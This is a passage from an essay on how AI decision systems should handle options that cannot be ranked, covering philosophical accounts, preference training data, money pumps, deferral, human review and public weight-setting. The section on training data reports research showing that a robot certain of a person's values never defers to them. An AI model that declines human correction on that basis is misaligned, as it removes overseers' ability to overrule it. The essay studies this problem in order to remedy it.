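| 0.6 | 7.60 | 7.64 | 6.20 |

B scores higher at one end of the range and A at the other, so the pair is unranked. The paint raises A's score at both ends without changing which option scores higher at either.

### Four explanations of an unranked pair

Philosophers agree that people face choices like the officer's, but they disagree about what makes those choices hard and about the vocabulary for discussing them. Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the word "incommensurable" covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

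Raz holds that the two options are incomparable, and that there is no further fact about which is better. A machine built on this view should stop looking for the better option. Whether it may then choose either one depends on what justifies a choice. If the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative, the machine cannot justify choosing either family. The economist Amartya Sen required only that no alternative be better, which would allow the machine to choose either.

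Ruth Chang thinks that many such options can be compared by a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The argument is open to doubt, because the same kind of reasoning by small steps leads to the false conclusion that losing hairs one at a time never makes anybody bald.

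Chang holds that a person can settle a choice between options on a par by committing to one, which creates a new reason to stay with it. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that machines can't do this because no known technology lets them revise their own aims as people do. Wang adds that giving them this ability might be dangerous. If Wang is right, the housing agency has to make the commitment, and its software should apply it to later cases.

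John Broome thinks some options cannot be ranked because "better" is vague, as "red" is. Housing A can be a borderline case of being better than housing B, just as a certain purple can be a borderline case of being redder than a certain orange. Each way of making "better" exact gives a complete ranking, and one option is definitely better than another only if all these rankings place it higher.

Broome once supported this view with a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson replied by imagining a holidaymaker for whom any large country is better than any country that isn't large, and nothing else matters. Ireland isn't large and France is a borderline case, so the principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. But that could be true only if France were definitely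 large. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Broome accepts that the principle fails here but still thinks vagueness explains hard choices best, partly because it comes in degrees. Elson also defends the vagueness view, but without the principle.

Degrees would be useful to a machine, which could report that most of the acceptable rankings put family A first. But that share depends on which rankings are included. If the weight on need is spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.6, A comes first for 52% of the range. If the range starts at 0.2, A comes first for only 39%.

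The last explanation is ignorance. One option may be better without anyone knowing which, and the paint doesn't settle the question because it barely changes the odds. If so, a machine should treat the ranking like any other uncertain fact, by assigning probabilities to it and looking for evidence.

Eckersley's two proposals fit different explanations of why options can't be ranked. In an example reported by MIT Technology Review, a system with a partial order ranks both friendly soldiers and friendly civilians above enemy soldiers but doesn't rank the two friendly groups against each other. A system with an uncertain ordering assigns a 75% chance to the ranking that puts friendly soldiers first and a 25% chance to the one that puts friendly civilians first. These percentages make sense if there is a right answer that the designers don't know, but if there isn't one, it is hard to say what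 the 75% is a probability of.

### Training data that forces a choice

Many AI systems use comparisons to learn what people value. Someone sees two options, such as two answers from a language model, and says which is better. A person who cannot rank them usually has to pick one anyway.

Wang points out that a choice made this way has at least three possible explanations, and that the record of the choice is the same in each case. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon after more thought.

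The usual methods of combining goals can't identify which choices are hard. A weighted sum ranks every pair of options, so it treats none as hard to compare. A list of undominated options leaves too many pairs unranked, including some that nobody finds hard. In Wang's example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, neither option dominates because only the second provides cake. Measuring how evenly a program spreads its probabilities over the options doesn't help either, because the spread can be even when the options are tied, when the facts are uncertain or when the choice is hard.

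In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) work out how forced choices affect a machine that learns from them. They assume that a person has two goals and, when forced to choose, weighs them slightly differently each time.

In the housing example, suppose the officer's weight on need varies between decisions and is equally likely to take any value from 0.3 to 0.6. Over many choices between A and B, the officer picks A 52% of the time and B 48%. A program that assumes one fixed scale will count some of these choices as mistakes. Yet if a third family scores 9 for need and 3 for benefit, the officer ranks A above it every time, because A scores higher on both. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person can appear error-prone in this way, and that the apparent errors are greatest where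 the goals conflict.

This affects whether the machine will let the person overrule it. Say a robot can carry out a new plan, keep the existing one (worth 8), or ask a person who picks the better plan 80% of the time:

| What the robot believes about the new plan | Value of going ahead | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly worth 10 | 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 |
| It is worth 16 or 4, with equal chances | 10 | ½ × (0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 8) + ½ × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4) = 10.8 |

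A robot that is certain of a person's values and treats the person as fallible has no reason to defer to them. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, robots that kept only a single best estimate of those values never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current way of aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start", because it hardly ever lets people say that two answers are incomparable. If people can say so and are rational, deferring to them is never dominated by acting alone. This means only that no other action serves every one of the person's goals better, so the robot may act alone when those goals conflict. Deferring is still dominated if the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain of their values.

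A survey could add a "can't compare" button, but Wang doubts that most respondents could tell an unranked pair from a tie or from uncertainty, and thinks that a panel of experts who could would be unrepresentative. A follow-up question could partly help. If someone calls two options equal, the survey can improve one slightly and ask again. If the options were really tied, the respondent will now prefer the improved one. This won't distinguish an unranked pair from uncertainty, but it would stop a program from recording both as ties.

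Wang's own suggestion is to give a machine several reward models with slightly different weights and have it report a preference only when they all agree. This is a software version of the housing table. Wang doesn't test it, and somebody still has to choose the range of weights. If the range is too narrow, the machine will almost always report a preference, and if it is too wide, the machine will fail to report one even for trivial choices.

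Wang also says that no current AI agent can identify a hard choice. Language models readily call choices hard, but Wang thinks they are playing the part of a decision-maker when they do. This may not matter to a housing agency as long as the model flags the cases that experienced officers would flag, which the agency could test.

### Led to a worse result

The standard defence of completeness is that somebody can lead an agent with gaps in its ranking, step by step, to a result it ranks below its starting point. Suppose a city's software can't rank an ambulance base in the north against one in the south. It has planned the northern base when a contractor offers the southern one instead, and it accepts because it ranks neither above the other. The contractor then offers the northern base with one ambulance fewer. The software can't rank that against the southern base either, so it accepts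 again. The city now has its original plan minus an ambulance. The contractor can charge a fee to restore the ambulance and then repeat the trades, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three replies, using Raz's example of a choice between careers in law and music. Nien-hê Hsieh answers that constantly switching careers defeats the point of having one, because a career rewards commitment. Broome answers that someone who chose law over a career in music has also turned down every worse career in music, and should not take one of those later unless they are willing to disown the earlier choice. Chang answers that committing to an option creates a reason to keep it.

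Broome's reply is the easiest to implement in software. The program records the options it has turned down and never accepts anything worse than one of them. It could swap the northern plan for the southern one, but it would then reject the reduced northern plan because it had already given up the better original. An even simpler rule is to switch only to something definitely better. Either rule prevents the money pump, so the objection doesn't show that an agent needs a complete ranking.

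A drawback of the rules is that the result depends on the order in which offers arrive. This hardly matters for an ambulance base, but on a waiting list, "keep the present choice unless another is better" gives priority to whoever was there first. Two patients with identical needs can fare differently because one arrived earlier.

Caspar Hare found another trap, which involves chance. Let A and B be unranked, and let A+ and B+ be slightly improved versions. One plan gives A+ if a fair coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. The other gives B on heads and A on tails. A+ and B are unranked, and so are B+ and A, so there seems to be no reason to prefer the first plan. But it offers the same gamble with an improvement added, and Hare thinks we should take it. A machine with several utility functions will choose the first plan if it calculates each plan's average value before comparing them,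 because the first plan has the higher average under every function. A machine that compares the plans outcome by outcome will find no reason to prefer it.

### Ways to act on an unranked pair

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that a partial order only postpones the choice, because when the system acts it must use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Spizzirri thinks asking every time doesn't scale. There are other ways to act, though each has drawbacks.

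The simplest rule is to pick any undominated option. In practice, a program following this rule often takes the first one on its list, which may be the oldest application or the lowest reference number. Nobody chose this policy, and it can repeatedly favour the same people. A lottery avoids this by giving everyone the same chance.

Economists have a more cautious rule, minimax regret, which picks the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, defines an action's regret as the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances.

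Say that a rent subsidy would keep between 40% and 70% of families housed, and a newer programme between 30% and 90%. Someone who looks only at the worst case chooses the subsidy, since 40% is better than 30%. But the subsidy could turn out to be 50 points worse than the alternative (90 − 40), while the new programme could be at most 40 points worse (70 − 30). Minimax regret therefore selects the new programme. If the agency can divide the families between the two, the rule does better still:

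share on the new programme = 50 / (50 + 40) ≈ 56%

The greatest possible regret then falls to about 22 points. Manski argues that splitting a population like this balances the two possible errors. He also accepts that no such rule can show that a choice is optimal, only that it is reasonable.

Manski's uncertainty is about facts, with an agreed measure of welfare. When the disagreement is about values, regret runs into the same trouble as expected choiceworthiness, because it needs a common scale. It also has an odd feature, which matters for waiting lists. These scores for three patients are invented:

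| | Score under the first view | Score under the second view | Greatest regret, A and B only | Greatest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Patient B | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Patient C | 15 | 0 | – | 8 |

Under the rule, B gets the organ when only A and B are on the list, but A gets it if C joins. B's doctors would find this hard to explain, because nothing about A or B has changed and C doesn't get the organ either.

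Eckersley preferred to have the system offer a menu of choices. In an example from MIT Technology Review, a medical system could offer one treatment that maximises lifespan, another that minimises suffering and a third that minimises cost. "Have the system be explicitly unsure," Eckersley said, "and hand the dilemma back to the humans." Carla Gomes, a computer scientist at Cornell, has used similar techniques to weigh clean energy from new Amazon dams against harm to rivers and wildlife. The last option is to defer, which means passing the case to a person without proposing any answers.

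| Method | Equal treatment | Delay | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any undominated option | An accidental rule may favour one group | None | Poor, unless someone wrote the rule down |
| Randomise | Equal chances, unequal results | None | The agency answers for using a lottery |
| Minimise the greatest regret | Same list, same result | None | The designers answer for the scales |
| Show a menu | Varies with the person choosing | Minutes to months | The person choosing, and whoever drew up the menu |
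| Defer | Varies with the reviewer | Minutes to months | The reviewer, if they had a real chance to decide |

### A strike, a bail hearing and a waiting list

A drone operator's software may find a target beside a group of civilians only eight seconds before the target is out of range. That is too little time to read a list of trade-offs, and an officer asked to approve the attack would mostly be approving the software's recommendation. A coin toss is quick, but no commander could defend it to the families of those killed. Minimising regret requires a common scale for civilian lives and military advantage, and no court has provided one.

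The remaining option is a default that someone sets in advance. For an attack like this one, the natural default is to hold fire, because the proportionality rule never requires an attack. Holding fire in every unranked case is stricter than the law, and it can also cause harm. If the target is a missile heading for a ship, doing nothing may kill the crew, so a different default might be reasonable. In either case, the commander who set the default can be asked to justify it, which could not fairly be asked of an officer who had eight seconds to decide and no time to think.

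A judge at a bail hearing has time to consider a menu of options. The menu could list release, release with supervision, cash bail and detention, each with an estimate of the risk and the expected days in jail. Here too, the law may provide a default. Where the state has to justify detention, a judge who cannot rank release against detention should release the defendant.

Chance already affects court decisions, because it can determine whether a defendant gets a lenient judge or a strict one. An open lottery would still be worse in one respect, because the defendant would have nothing to appeal against except the use of the lottery. A judge can give reasons, which the defendant can challenge on appeal.

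Lotteries are easier to defend on a waiting list, where someone must go without and the candidates may have equally good claims. Britain's liver allocation scheme already uses a draw to set some livers aside for patients with rarer conditions. Referring every offer to a committee would be worse for everyone, because organs deteriorate while the committee deliberates.

The menu can still be useful if people choose from it once, before any particular patient is involved. Wang describes a project by Bertsimas and colleagues, who used American records to simulate hundreds of rules for sharing livers between regions. For each rule, they recorded the deaths, the differences in access between regions and the distance the organs travelled. They then discarded the dominated rules and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers pick a rule, it ranks every patient automatically.

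This answers much of Spizzirri's worry about scale, since people make one hard choice instead of thousands. It also treats patients alike, because the same rule applies to all of them. But the chosen rule is a total order over patients, so the software doesn't show the uncertainty about values that existed when the committee met.

### Whether human review works

Menus and deferral both depend on people deciding well when a machine refers a case to them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The promise of oversight can also make a faulty tool look acceptable and shift blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who used it. Green proposes that before adopting a tool, agencies show that it is suitable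 and that the planned oversight works, and submit this justification to public review.

Over-reliance on computer advice is well documented. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies, mostly from health care, and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. Training doesn't seem to eliminate the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan who had all been taught to use AI critically. Doctors whose language model gave some deliberately wrong advice made worse diagnoses than those whose model did not.

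Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before the clinics introduced it. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else might explain part of the fall.

People can also trust a tool too little, as many of the judges who overrode bail algorithms seem to have done. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person.

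Nearly all this research counts mistakes against a known answer. That makes it strong evidence about diagnosis but weaker evidence about unranked pairs, which may have no correct answer. Researchers can still check whether reviewers treat like cases alike, and often they don't. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. A system that defers only its hardest cases sends reviewers the ones on which they are most likely to disagree.

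An agency could reduce the inconsistency by having two people review each deferred case separately and publishing how often they agree. It could also send reviewers some cases with known answers to check whether they are still paying attention. Both checks take time that a drone operator doesn't have, though a housing office may.

Wang raises a different concern about accountability. A random choice partly releases decision-makers from responsibility, because their own reasons no longer determine the result. This concern is fair when a judge flips a coin, but it is less worrying when an agency publishes its lottery in advance, because outsiders can check that the draw was honest and argue about whether there should be a lottery.

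### Letting the public set the weights

People can vote on the weights instead of deciding case by case. Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. A patient often has a willing donor whose kidney doesn't match. An exchange finds other pairs in the same position, so that each donor gives to another pair's patient. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the software picks one without considering who the patients are.

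The researchers proceeded like this:

1. They asked members of the public which facts about patients should count.
2. They described patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems, and had people choose between them two at a time.
3. They fitted a statistical model that turned the choices into a weight for each type of patient.
4. They let the exchange use these weights only to choose among sets of swaps with the same, highest possible number of transplants.

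The fourth step limits the public's influence because the weights only break ties that would otherwise be broken arbitrarily, without reducing the total number of transplants. Even so, in simulations the types of patient whom the public ranked low received fewer kidneys. Breaking ties the same way in every round can leave one group waiting much longer, which a random tie-break would not do.

Some of the same researchers later addressed the forced choices. In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), McElfresh and colleagues let participants answer "flip a coin" when comparing kidney patients, and compared models of why people give that answer. For instance, the two patients might seem alike, or the reasons might conflict. This is some evidence against Wang's pessimism about the extra button, though we still can't tell from that answer whether a person sees a tie or an unranked pair.

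*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) went further and gave the people affected a say in the whole ranking. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own views by comparing pairs of possible deliveries or writing rules about things like distance and poverty. When a donation came in, each person's model ranked the possible recipients. The software gave more points for higher places, added up each recipient's points and showed the leading candidates to the staff member who made the decision. In tests on past donations, this sent more food to poorer areas without lengthening the journeys.

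A Borda count, which adds up points for places, always produces a ranking, so it must break one of Arrow's conditions. Adding a new food bank to the list can make two others change places, just as adding patient C put A ahead of B. A charity with a delivery every day can accept this, because a food bank that misses one delivery may well get the next.

A points total also doesn't show how much people disagreed. Two food banks can get the same total because everybody thought they were similar, or because the donors ranked one first and the recipients ranked it last. The staff member could see each group's rankings as well as the total, and would then know which close decisions needed some thought.
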